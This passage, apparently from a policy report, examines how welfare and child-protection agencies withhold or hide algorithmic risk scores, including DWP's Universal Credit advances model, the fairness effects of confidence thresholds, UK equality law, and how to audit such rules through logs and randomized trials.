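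In August the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens and some other Europeans living in the UK, closed its own inquiry without further action. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) accepts that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model and that safeguards are in place. This conclusion doesn't explain the higher referral rate, and outsiders can't check it because the evidence is classified. Amsterdam's Smart Check didn't use nationality either, but wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality more often.

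In October the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP answered in *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026) that it uses no AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. The answer is consistent with the advances model only if a caseworker's review of a held payment doesn't count as an investigation, though a claimant who has to produce documents before getting any money may think it does.

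The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch wants DWP to pause any model with unexplained disparities. Both it and the Public Law Project object to DWP's secrecy. DWP's December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, withholds 17 fields, including the quantity of data and how often DWP uses the tool. DWP says these details could help fraudsters. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) examined 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud tools and found that DWP had fully answered only seven.

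A blind referral doesn't require this secrecy. The caseworker must not know how a particular request reached her, but the public can know how many requests the model refers and how often caseworkers refuse them. Although a list of the model's inputs might help someone write a convincing false claim, a refusal rate seems unlikely to.

### The cost of not knowing why

Suppose the model gives a request a high score because the bank account listed on it also appears on somebody else's claim. The claimant has given her mother's account while she waits to open her own. A caseworker who knew about the shared account could settle the matter with one question. A caseworker who didn't know might ask for payslips and a tenancy agreement, which would delay the payment without explaining why the account is shared. If the request were fraudulent, the caseworker might approve it because those documents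 looked genuine.

Caseworkers who aren't shown the score or the reasons for it can't report when those reasons are wrong. When Allegheny County's software showed false scores, staff could compare them with the family's records. A caseworker who sees only ordinary requests can't tell that the model has misread the same field in each one. Managers have to catch such faults themselves, for example by checking whether the ratio to the control group falls.

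The claimant also has nobody to ask why DWP held her payment. She can appeal a refusal, but the caseworker can't explain the hold. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes a man whom DWP selected for a Targeted Case Review. He said its demands for evidence put him under "psychological strain", which the lack of explanation made worse. Selman argues that people should know when an automated tool plays a part in a decision about them. DWP could meet much of this objection by sending claimants an explanation after the decision, when it can no longer influence the caseworker.

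An office could also show the caseworker a fact to check, such as "this bank account appears on another claim", without the score or its source. Requests in the control group would need similar prompts, or staff would soon learn to tell the two groups apart. A prompt might still make an innocent detail look suspicious, and nobody appears to have tested such prompts in a benefits office.

Blind referral suits fraud screening because the score is mainly useful there for picking cases. It is less useful at a child protection hotline, where the team reads every referral anyway. In the Colorado trial, the benefit seems to have come from what teams discussed after they saw the score. A county could still use blind referral to recheck referrals its team has closed. A supervisor would review a mix of high-scoring and randomly chosen ones without seeing the scores.

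## Which groups have their scores withheld more often

Britain's advances model refers some age groups and nationalities far more often than others. A rule for withholding scores can affect groups just as unevenly, even if it applies one threshold to everyone and uses no information about race, sex or age.

Suppose an agency has 8,000 cases from group A and 2,000 from group B. Its tool withholds a score whenever a measure of doubt exceeds a fixed limit, which happens in 10 percent of group A's cases (800) and 30 percent of group B's (600). Group B accounts for 20 percent of all cases but 43 percent of those without a score. A manager who knows only that the tool scores 86 percent of all cases won't notice that it scores 70 percent of group B's.

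### How one threshold produces different rates

The agency may have less data on people like those in group B. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) shows how this can happen with Adult, a set of U.S. census records that researchers use to test predictions of income. The paper sorts people into cells whose members are identical on every recorded variable. It finds that 37 percent of non-white people are in cells of 25 or fewer people, compared with 9 percent of white people.

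Estimates are less certain when they are based on fewer people. If k of n similar people had an outcome, a standard cautious estimate of the next person's chance is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 20 percent when none of three people had it and about 1 percent when none of 100 did. O'Neill and Costello argue that a confidence threshold therefore withholds scores most often from the smallest groups, which tend to be minorities.

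A public agency may hold less data on the majority group than on minorities, because its records come largely from people's use of public services. In 2020 Allegheny County began to use a model based on county records to rank homeless people for supportive housing. Staff must also give a client a survey if the county has little data on her, for example because she arrived within the past 90 days. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) found that white clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to take the survey, largely because the county's data on them were poorer.

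The model still produces a score and the higher of the two results counts, so this is not strictly withholding. The survey can raise a client's priority but never lower it. Among clients who took it, housing programs enrolled white people much more often than Black people. The researchers, one of whom leads the center that developed the model, found no such gap among clients ranked by the model alone. They attribute the gap partly to eligibility factors such as veteran status and chronic homelessness, so the survey may explain only some of it.

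Poor calibration within a group can also raise its withholding rate. Suppose a tool withholds scores between 40 and 60 percent, and it scores 1,000 cases at 50 percent. The outcome occurs in 440 of the 800 cases from group A and 60 of the 200 from group B. The scores look perfectly calibrated overall, because the outcome occurs in 500 of the 1,000 cases, but the rate in group B is only 30 percent. A correct score for group B would have been outside the band, so the tool withheld those 200 scores because of an error that the agency could fix.

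Sometimes a tool withholds more scores for one group because that group's outcomes are harder to predict. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested a tool that predicts students' answers and withholds about a fifth of its predictions. It withheld 19 to 22 percent regardless of gender, but 15 to 18 percent for younger students and 22 to 29 percent for older ones, probably because older students get harder questions. The researchers did not consider this unfair. An agency could make the same argument if it had ruled out thin records and poor calibration as causes.

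How a tool measures doubt also affects which groups have their scores withheld. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) proves that a single threshold gives every group equal coverage at every setting only if the measure is statistically independent of group membership. The paper also tests three image models on photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds, with the threshold set to give about 80 percent coverage. With a common measure, coverage for the worst-off group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure. In the invented agency, the difference is 16 points.

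A different measure reduced the gap to between 4 and 6 points but added about two errors per 100 answers. On a second set of photographs, the same change added about four errors per 100. For one model, it was no better than mixing random noise into the original measure. Enough noise will always even out withholding across groups, because it makes the choice of cases arbitrary, so an agency should check that any remedy does better than noise.

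A system can withhold predictions at similar rates across groups. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models on resampled versions of the same data and withheld a prediction unless at least 87 of them agreed. On records of U.S. defendants, this rule would have withheld almost half the predictions, at nearly the same rate for white and non-white people. On an older version of the Adult dataset, it withheld more predictions about men than about women. Across all their datasets, the researchers rarely found large differences between groups.

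They also argue that uneven withholding can be better than giving one group arbitrary predictions. In the Adult data, about 40 percent of the predictions they withheld would have been wrong, compared with 17 percent of all predictions. When they averaged many models before checking for agreement, the tool withheld less and treated men and women more alike, but its error rate on the cases it still predicted rose from 8 to 14 percent.

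### When withholding widens the gap in accuracy

A tool can also become less accurate for a group as it withholds more of that group's scores. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found an example in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, where they raised the confidence threshold on five collections of images and text. Average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy for the worst-served group in a set of celebrity photographs fell as the model withheld more predictions about hair color. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 65 to 75 percent when the model withheld half its answers, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77 to 95 percent. The other three collections gave mixed results.

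The cause is wrong predictions made with high confidence, which no confidence threshold removes. The table adds invented counts of right and wrong predictions for the agency's 10,000 cases.

| | Accuracy if all are scored | Withheld (right / wrong) | Still scored (right / wrong) | Accuracy of those still scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 91.5% | 480 / 320 | 6,840 / 360 | 95.0% |
| Group B | 56.5% | 360 / 240 | 770 / 630 | 55.0% |
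| Everyone | 84.5% | 840 / 560 | 7,610 / 990 | 88.5% |

The agency would report that withholding raised accuracy by four points. But group B lost 30 percent of its scores, and its remaining scores are slightly less accurate on average than before.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern using the margin, which is the model's confidence in a prediction, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the predictions with margins near zero. Accuracy is then the share of the remaining, confident predictions that are correct. If the model made many of a group's errors with high confidence, removing the low-confidence predictions can leave a higher proportion of errors.

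For example, suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the tool withholds every prediction with confidence below 1. If the tool is 90 percent accurate for the first group before withholding, it withholds 38 percent of that group's scores and is 98 percent accurate on the rest. If it is 40 percent accurate for the second group, it withholds 67 percent and is 32 percent accurate on the rest. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric curves of this kind, accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts above 50 percent and falls if it starts below. Group B in the table starts above 50 percent but still loses accuracy because its errors are skewed towards high confidence.

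When a model is confidently wrong, it has often relied on a shortcut. One of the five collections consisted of chest X-rays, and the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis. Child protection models that rely on a family's earlier contact with the agency have a similar weakness with families who are new to the county.

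The researchers chose collections in which earlier work had found such shortcuts, so their results give little idea of how common the problem is in welfare data. But the fix they tested could work there too. They trained models to reduce the error of the group with the highest error, rather than the average error. Raising the threshold on these models improved accuracy for every group. The method requires data on people's groups during training, but not when the tool scores a new case. Many agencies would struggle to supply even that. DWP, for instance, has too little data on claimants' race or disability to publish comparisons.

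### Setting a withholding rate for each group

An agency can instead decide in advance how often the tool should withhold scores from each group. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, designed a method that works with any existing model. The agency chooses the coverage it wants for each group, such as 86 percent for both A and B. It then supplies a sample of cases from each group, but doesn't need to know their outcomes. An algorithm finds each group's band of scores to withhold and cut-off for flagging, so that the tool makes as few errors as possible while matching the coverage targets and flagging the same share of scored cases in every group.

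The method's guarantee holds however good the original model is. With two groups and a sample of 2,000 cases from group B, the formula implies a 95 percent probability that coverage for that group will be within about 5.5 percentage points of the target. With 10,000 cases, the margin falls to 2.4 points. The guarantee on equal flagging is much weaker. Even with 10,000 cases from each group, it allows a group's flagging rate to differ from the overall rate by up to 32 points, and reducing that to three points takes about a million cases from each. These are worst-case limits. In experiments on the Adult data, the method met both conditions well, though results varied more on a set of only 1,000 credit records.

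Because the guarantee can hold even for a bad model, it does not ensure good scores. Equal withholding also has drawbacks. If the hypothetical agency still hands over 1,400 cases but withholds 14 percent of each group's scores, it will show 320 scores from group B that it previously considered too doubtful. If it instead raises group A's withholding rate to 30 percent, it will hand over 3,000 cases, more than twice as many.

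Flagging every group at the same rate would have helped the claimants aged 55 to 65 whom Britain's advances model seems to refer too often. But if fraud is more common in one group, equal rates mean the tool must either miss some of that group's fraud or flag more honest people in other groups.

The tool also requires data on each person's group when it scores her case, and two people with the same score may be treated differently because they belong to different groups. The method adds a tiny random amount to each score to break ties. On a scale from 1 to 20, ties would be frequent, and chance could decide which of two claimants with a score of 12 has it withheld, which a caseworker would find hard to explain. Finally, Schreuder and Chzhen assume that staff will decide the withheld cases accurately and fairly, and they warn users not to overlook this assumption.

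### Indirect discrimination and the case for a warning

Unequal withholding could be unlawful in Britain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines under the UK's Equality Act 2010 two ways to handle an uncertain prediction. A system can hide the prediction from the person who decides, or it can use selective friction, which in this paper is a yellow flag beside the prediction.

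The Act forbids direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. Sargeant and colleagues think a threshold on uncertainty is unlikely to count, because uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership. Indirect discrimination is the greater risk, and a court would consider it in three steps:

1. There must be a rule that applies to everyone. "Withhold the prediction if uncertainty exceeds the limit" is such a rule.
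2. The rule must put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues argue that it does if the model is more often uncertain about them, because they then wait longer for a manual review and depend more on which official they get.
3. The organization can still defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as fewer wrong refusals. It would have to show that hiding predictions does reduce errors, and that no less discriminatory method would do.

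Selective friction has an advantage at the third step because everyone goes through the same process and the official keeps whatever information the prediction contains. An organization that hides predictions therefore has to explain why a warning would not have been enough. Sargeant and colleagues also mention recalibration and separate thresholds for each group as alternatives. Recalibration seems safer, because a threshold that openly depends on a claimant's race could itself be direct discrimination, which an organization generally cannot justify.

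The argument rests on the assumptions that the model is well calibrated overall but not within groups, that its uncertainty is the entropy of a single yes-or-no prediction (so the rule hides only middling scores), and that officials have been trained in what the flag means. The two hypothetical cases are a lender that uses a model to assess loan applicants and a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending.

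Sargeant and colleagues say they don't know whether friction leads to better decisions. They worry most about an official who sees a favorable but uncertain prediction, treats the warning as a reason for suspicion and refuses the loan. If officials do this more often to minority applicants, the warning harms the people it was meant to protect. Research they cite suggests that most overrides of a model are no better than random or favor already advantaged people.

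Other evidence for warnings is not encouraging. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allows judges to see a reoffending score at sentencing only with written warnings about its limits, but critics doubt that the warnings make judges more skeptical, because judges have little means of evaluating the tool. In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment, showing the prediction beside the deferral notice removed most of the notice's benefit. Hiding predictions has drawbacks too. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more conditions when the model deferred. No group in that experiment saw a prediction with a warning, so it doesn't show whether hiding a prediction is better than showing it with a warning.

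Organizations may also find warnings attractive because they could help them avoid legal safeguards. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, certain safeguards for automated decisions apply only if no person is meaningfully involved. An official who sees a flagged prediction and approves it every time might count as involved. Sargeant and colleagues therefore recommend that organizations record each flag, whether the official agreed with the prediction, and why.

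### From loans and sentencing to benefits and child protection

The Equality Act covers public functions as well as services, so its ban on indirect discrimination applies to a British benefits office or a council's child protection team. Unlike private lenders, these bodies must also consider in advance how their work affects equality. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and the finding did not require proof that it was. An agency that buys a scoring tool without asking how well it is calibrated for different groups would risk a similar finding.

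In fraud screening, the disadvantage depends on what the office does with unscored claims. If it holds them all for review, 30 percent of group B will wait for their money, compared with 10 percent of group A, much like the slower loan decisions. If the office pays unscored claims, nobody waits and there may be no disadvantage.

Selective friction is less useful here than in lending. A warning only works if someone reads it, and in most benefits offices nobody looks at a claim that the model hasn't flagged. To show the warning, the office would have to send the claim to a caseworker, which would cause the same delay as hiding the score. A warning would also remove the protection against anchoring that DWP's blind referrals provide.

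At a hotline, by contrast, hiding a score removes information but creates no separate queue. Whether this disadvantages a group depends on how the team decides without the score. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that when teams had no scores, lower-risk Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at similar risk. The groups were very small, but if this result is typical, hiding more scores for Black children would expose their families to needless investigations.

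Elsewhere, staff may be fairer than the score, as a study of Allegheny County's caseworkers suggested. The county later told the researchers that a variable they had used to identify children contained errors, so they re-ran their analysis with a corrected one in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). A British council could not assume that its teams resemble those in either county. It would need to compare decisions made with and without scores for each group, and the results would also be its best evidence if someone challenged the rule.

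The legal argument may be stronger for rules that check records than for the entropy rule that Sargeant and colleagues analyze. A rule such as "no score if the file is less than 90 days old" will affect recent immigrants more than most people, and the Act treats nationality as part of race. But poverty and a recent move are not protected characteristics, so a claimant who has only moved from Leeds to Bristol could not challenge the rule on either ground. No one could challenge a rule that withholds scores for newborns as age discrimination either, because this part of the Act doesn't protect people under 18 from age discrimination.

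### When a missing score is an advantage

Sargeant and colleagues mostly treat a prediction as a benefit to the person it is about. That makes sense for a borrower with a good record, but less sense for someone who may come under suspicion because of it.

*How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), by the human rights data nonprofit HRDAG, describes the possible consequences of an unfair high-risk flag for parents in Allegheny County, including a child's removal and a long fight to regain custody. HRDAG also reports that the tool flagged people who had used the county's mental health services. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the related concern that relying on such scores could disadvantage families who have asked the government for help. A mother in such a family might be glad if the tool withheld her score.

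*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that a rule that works well for most people will always fail some, through no fault of their own. It says that before applying a rule to someone, an agency should consider how far the rule takes account of that person's circumstances, how uncertain the prediction is and how much harm a mistake would do. The person should not have to prove that the rule is wrong in their case. On this view, withholding scores more often for one group may be proper caution if the model's predictions about its members are more uncertain.

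Suppose the invented agency is a benefits office that pays unscored claims. If the model would have flagged 150 of group B's 600 withheld claims, and four in five of those 150 are honest, withholding spares 120 honest people a fraud check and lets 30 fraudulent claims through. The office might accept that tradeoff. But people who commit fraud could learn that claims with little history are not scored, and the office would then have to check those claims another way, perhaps at random.

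When a high score brings help, people without a score may not get that help. Allegheny County's Hello Baby program uses a model to decide which families with newborns to offer extra support. *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that the county also offers every family a basic level of service, which is a safety net for those with little data, such as immigrants and refugees. An agency that offers help can use a basic service like this to limit the harm of unequal withholding without equalizing how often each group's scores are withheld.

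A child protection score can bring suspicion on a parent and help to a child. The parent may be better off if the team never sees a high score, but the Colorado trial suggests that the child may not be. If a county withholds scores more often for one group, it may spare some of that group's parents an investigation but leave some of its children without protection.

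## How to audit a withholding rule, and what audits have covered

An agency that withholds scores in some cases can learn the outcomes of those cases only if someone tracks them. Auditors of welfare and child protection tools have mostly studied cases that received a score, so their work is more useful for its methods than for what it shows about withholding.

### What auditors have measured

Allegheny County published a summary of its second evaluation in September 2023. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University compared about 31,000 children from before the county had a scoring tool, mostly from 2015 and 2016, with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. All the children were named in GPS referrals, which hotline staff may close. The researchers made the same comparison for CPS referrals, which get no score because the county must investigate them all. If GPS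 and CPS referrals changed in the same way, the tool was probably not the cause.

After the county introduced the tool, investigations became less likely to end with the county opening a case for services, by 20 percent for GPS referrals and 18 percent for CPS referrals. Because the two declines were similar, the county attributes them to other policies rather than the scores. New referrals within six months became less common among GPS children and more common among CPS children, and the racial gap in opened cases shrank by 92 percent for GPS referrals and 15 percent for CPS referrals. These differences between the groups are more likely to reflect the scores, or the policies that the county introduced with them.

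The evidence on removals from home is weaker. Removals fell significantly among GPS children and fell less among CPS children, where the drop could be due to chance. That doesn't establish that the two groups differed, and the summary contains no direct test of the difference. Most of the later period was also during the pandemic, which may have affected reports of neglect differently from reports of violence.

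Staff had no choice about whether to investigate CPS referrals, so those referrals do not show what staff do when a tool withholds a doubtful score. The summary gives no separate results for GPS referrals that the tool could not score.

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a commercial platform to find candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, staff shortlisted 7.4 percent of women and 9.5 percent of men.

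Nobody recorded which candidates the platform filtered out, so the auditor could not check whether some groups were left out more often. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce but do not appear in the data, and the audit could not establish why. An agency that doesn't log its unscored cases will likewise be unable to check whether some groups go unscored more often.

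Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, tested chatbots rather than risk scores. They asked the unemployment chatbots of 26 U.S. states three questions. Fourteen chatbots gave useful answers about how to file a claim, but only six gave useful answers about whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify.

The researchers then put 11 harder questions to the five chatbots that used generative AI. Indiana's answered all 11 and got ten right, Michigan's answered eight and got six right, and South Dakota's answered six and got three right. These counts give coverage and selective error, though for questions instead of cases. In the three-question test, Ho and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as unhelpful. Auditors of a withholding rule would also have to check whether the refusal was justified.

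### Wisconsin's payment holds

A closer match is a tool that Wisconsin's unemployment agency used during the pandemic, when it had a large backlog of claims. The agency puts a hold on a claim when it can't immediately verify that the person is eligible. With Google's help, it trained a model on past decisions. The tool either removed a hold, so the payment could go ahead, or left it for staff to review. Officials said they didn't deny anyone benefits because of the tool.

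Ho and colleagues report that the tool removed 169,257 holds between December 2020 and June 2021. Its projected error rate varied by week from 5.5 to 26.8 percent. Applying the lowest and highest weekly rates to the whole period gives a range of about 9,300 to 45,400 wrongly removed holds. The head of the unemployment division nevertheless said the AI had "made no mistakes".

While designing the tool, the agency had measured errors for each type of hold by comparing the model's predictions with staff decisions. The weekly figures probably varied because the mix of holds varied. Such a projection can't show whether a model has become less accurate since its launch. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Report 21-23* (2021) found a significant deficiency in how the agency monitored the model's accuracy. It also recommended ongoing checks on whether the model was right to remove holds. According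 to Ho and colleagues, the agency rejected this recommendation, apparently because it took it as a demand to retrain the model.

Nobody reported how many holds the tool considered and left for staff, how long those claimants waited, or how staff decided their claims. Ho and colleagues could only estimate that the tool accounted for roughly 22.5 percent of the holds the agency removed in that period.

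They also describe a federal study of simpler software that prepares food assistance renewals and flags those a worker should review. In Connecticut, the average time to a decision rose after the state began using the software. Some workers thought its requests for review came from a colleague who was shirking. The software followed fixed rules, but this is rare field evidence of staff misreading a hand-over.

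| Audit or evaluation | Accuracy | Group gaps | Effect on decisions | Cases without a score or answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County, second evaluation | Indirectly, from later referrals and removals | Yes | Yes, before and after | Only those the law excludes |
| Colorado trial | No | Yes | Yes, at random | Yes, but hidden at random |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot | Yes | Yes | No | No |
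| Britain's advances model | Yes, from refusals | Yes | No | No |
| Barcelona's employment agency | No | Yes | No | Nobody recorded them |
| State unemployment chatbots | Yes | No | No | Counted as unhelpful |
| Wisconsin's payment holds | Projected only | No | No | Number unknown |

No known audit reports both how often a tool in use at these agencies withheld its output because of uncertainty and what happened to those cases. Some agencies may have unpublished figures.

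### What to record from the first day

An audit depends on a log that the agency starts when it switches the rule on, because the agency can't reliably reconstruct one later. For each case where the system withholds a recommendation, the log should record the date, the reason in words, the model version, the threshold in force, who received the case, what that person decided and when. If two reasons apply, such as missing wage records and a score close to the cut-off, the log should list both.

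The software should also calculate the score whenever it can and store it where the people deciding the case can't see it. A score recalculated a year later may differ because the file has changed. An agency that buys its software needs a contractual right to these hidden scores. Barcelona's agency had no access to its vendor's matching logic or to any fairness tests. If a vendor won't share hidden scores, an outside auditor can instead use the comparison at the threshold that Palomba and colleagues describe.

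An auditor who has the hidden scores can see which reasons for withholding are good. Suppose a benefits office withheld recommendations on 400 claims, staff decided them all, and a careful later check established the truth about each.

| Reason for withholding | Claims | Only staff were right | Only the hidden score was right | Gain from using staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing wage records | 100 | 45 | 5 | 40 points |
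| Score in the middle band | 300 | 25 | 35 | −3 points |
| All | 400 | 70 | 40 | 7.5 points |

On the remaining claims, staff and the score were both right or both wrong, so those claims don't affect the comparison. The overall gain of 7.5 percentage points comes entirely from the claims with missing records. In the middle band, staff did no better than the score and may have done worse, although a difference of ten claims in 300 could easily be chance. The office should keep the rule on missing records and review whether the middle band is worth the reviewers' time.

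A hotline needs a different comparison, between the team's decisions with and without the score. A log can't supply that, but a trial can.

### Outcomes, groups and waiting times

Staff decisions are a poor measure of the truth, since the audit is partly testing whether staff decide well. A benefits office can have a second reviewer recheck a random sample of claims without seeing the first decision. The sample should include claims that the tool cleared, to catch its confident mistakes. A county can follow children through hospital records, as the Colorado trial did. It should follow scored and unscored children for the same length of time.

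The auditor also has to decide what counts as one case. In Allegheny County's second evaluation, the researchers treated referrals within 14 days of each other as a single episode, since staff may handle them together. A county that counted each referral separately could record three withheld scores for one family referred three times in a week.

For each group, the audit should give the number of cases, the share without a score, the reasons, the decisions and the later outcomes. The auditor should also compare groups within each type of case, because the gap in mid-range salaries did not show in Barcelona's figures for all jobs combined. Missing data can undermine these comparisons, and 24 percent of the Barcelona records lacked the candidate's gender. Results can also change without anyone changing the software. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed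 from 6.5 to 1.3 percentage points in five years, although the auditor found no record of retraining or any other deliberate step to reduce it. An agency would therefore need to repeat the comparison every year.

Accuracy can improve while service gets worse. Ho and colleagues recount that the U.S. tax agency's phone line gave wrong or incomplete answers to 38 percent of questions in 1987 and 9 percent by 2008. But by then the agency's target allowed for nearly three in ten callers who wanted to speak to a person not getting through, with an average wait of almost 12 minutes for the rest. An office that sends doubtful claims to its best reviewers can likewise report very few errors while the queue grows.

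The audit should report the median wait for unscored claims and the wait of the slowest tenth, alongside the same figures for scored claims. It should also count undecided claims and claimants who gave up. If the error rate excludes them, a long queue will make the office look more accurate.

### Showing doubtful scores at random

An agency can test whether withholding improves decisions by showing the score on a random half of the cases in the doubtful band and hiding it on the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for analyzing such a trial. The method compares decisions made by people alone, by people with a tool's advice, and by the tool alone.

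Suppose a county randomizes 2,000 doubtful referrals. The difference in needless investigations between the two halves of the trial can be calculated, even though selective labels mean nobody can count the needless investigations themselves.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, and the child later came to harm | 60 | 50 |
| Closed, and the child did not come to harm | 540 | 570 |
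| Investigated | 400 | 380 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Per 1,000 referrals, teams that saw the score missed ten fewer children and correctly left 30 more families alone. The county assigned referrals at random, so each half should contain about the same number of children who would have been safe without an investigation. If teams with the score left 30 more of these children's families alone, they must have needlessly investigated 30 fewer. Showing the score therefore prevented 40 errors, so this county's withholding rule was doing harm.

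If the tool decided alone, the method could give only a range for the difference between its error rate and the teams'. Suppose the tool would have closed 50 of the 400 referrals that teams investigated without a score. In each case, either the tool or the team might have been wrong, so the range would be ten percentage points wide unless other data narrowed it. The range is smaller when people and the tool mostly agree.

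The analyst can use the same data to estimate how showing the score affects errors for different kinds of referral, and then look for a rule that shows it only where it helps. A complicated rule needs more cases than a simple one, because with enough categories the score will appear to help in some of them by chance.

The method assumes the score affects the family only through the team's decision. This assumption could fail if an investigator told a mother that she had scored 19, because knowing the score might change her behavior. The method also defines a mistake by what would happen if the team closed the referral. It counts closing a referral as wrong even if the child would have come to harm despite an investigation, so it measures how well teams recognize danger rather than how much harm they prevent.

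### The bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial they had run in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or requires a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool, rates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge saw the ratings and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests from an interim dataset of around 40 percent of the trial's cases.

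The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 70 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 75 percent when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation had no significant effect on the judge's error rate. Following the tool in every case would have required more people to post cash needlessly. A language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge, although current models are far more capable.

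The best rule the researchers found would show the recommendation only when the risks of missing court and of a new crime were fairly high and the tool also warned of violence. Compared with never showing the recommendation, this would have lowered the error rate by one percentage point, a gain so small that it could disappear on new cases. The rule is also based on the level of risk, not on uncertainty about the score, so it doesn't test the kind of withholding an agency would use for thin or faulty records.

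The conclusions depend on how bad each mistake is considered to be. For new violent crime, the judge alone did better than the tool alone if a needless cash requirement is at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrongful release. For a county that considers a missed danger four times as bad as a needless intervention, the ratio is 0.25, and the trial could not establish which did better.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question the trial's design. Only one judge took part, and that judge saw scores only on even-numbered cases. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a score only half the time may largely ignore it. Suppose a judge follows the tool over her own view 40 percent of the time when she sees scores on half her cases, but 60 percent when she always sees them. If following every recommendation would raise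 the share of people who must post cash by 30 percentage points, a trial on half her cases would measure an effect of 12 points, but full use would have an effect of 18.

A trial that shows a judge warnings in half her cases can also exaggerate their effect. If she can act on only a limited number of warnings, she may follow a smaller share of them when she sees them in every case. Raji and Liu recommend varying the share of cases with scores between decision-makers as well as between cases. Their evidence comes from a mathematical model and simulations based on the bail data, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

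A trial within the doubtful band should be less affected by changes in teams' habits. If a county withholds a tenth of its scores and shows half of those at random, its teams see scores on 95 percent of referrals instead of 90, a difference unlikely to change how they work. The county should still keep each household in the same half of the trial, so that a team does not see a family's score in March and find it missing in May.

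### How many cases a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of cases in each is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The number 7.85 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. To detect a fall in errors from 20 to 15 percent, each group needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 cases. That is 1,800 doubtful cases in all. If the tool withholds a tenth of its scores, the agency has to handle 18,000 cases to collect them.

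| Error rates to tell apart | Doubtful cases per group | Total cases if a tenth are doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 15% | 900 | 18,000 |
| 20% and 18% | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 10,800 | 216,000 |

The Colorado trial collected 2,832 referrals in about 16 months. At that pace, collecting 18,000 referrals would take more than eight years, and the county would probably have replaced the model by then.

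Even 900 per group is enough only if the agency learns whether each decision was right, as a benefits office could by rechecking every claim in the trial. A hotline has to use the families it did not investigate to estimate how many of its investigations were needless, which makes the estimate less precise. If closure rates were like those in the example of 2,000 referrals, detecting a five-point fall in errors would take about 2,250 referrals per group, or 45,000 in all. Siblings add less information than unrelated children, so the county should count households rather than children.

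A single county will therefore rarely be able to run this trial alone. Several counties with the same tool could pool their cases, or a state could run the trial for all of them. The county could also widen the doubtful band during the trial. If the band held a fifth of scores rather than a tenth, the trial would need half as many referrals, though the result would apply to a less doubtful set of scores. Getting enough cases is easier in a large benefits program. A tenth of Britain's Universal Credit advances would be 140,000 cases a year.

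Small agencies can still keep the log, recheck a sample and measure delays. They should not take "no significant difference" as evidence that withholding is harmless. With 200 doubtful referrals in each group, a trial would miss a real fall in errors from 20 to 15 percent about three times out of four.

### Whether it is fair to randomize

A parent could reasonably object to a county deciding at random whether the people judging her family see a score. Hiding a score that would have revealed a danger may leave a child unprotected, and showing a wrong score may lead to an investigation of her family. She can't give consent in advance, because nobody knows which families will be referred, and asking her during the case could change her behavior.

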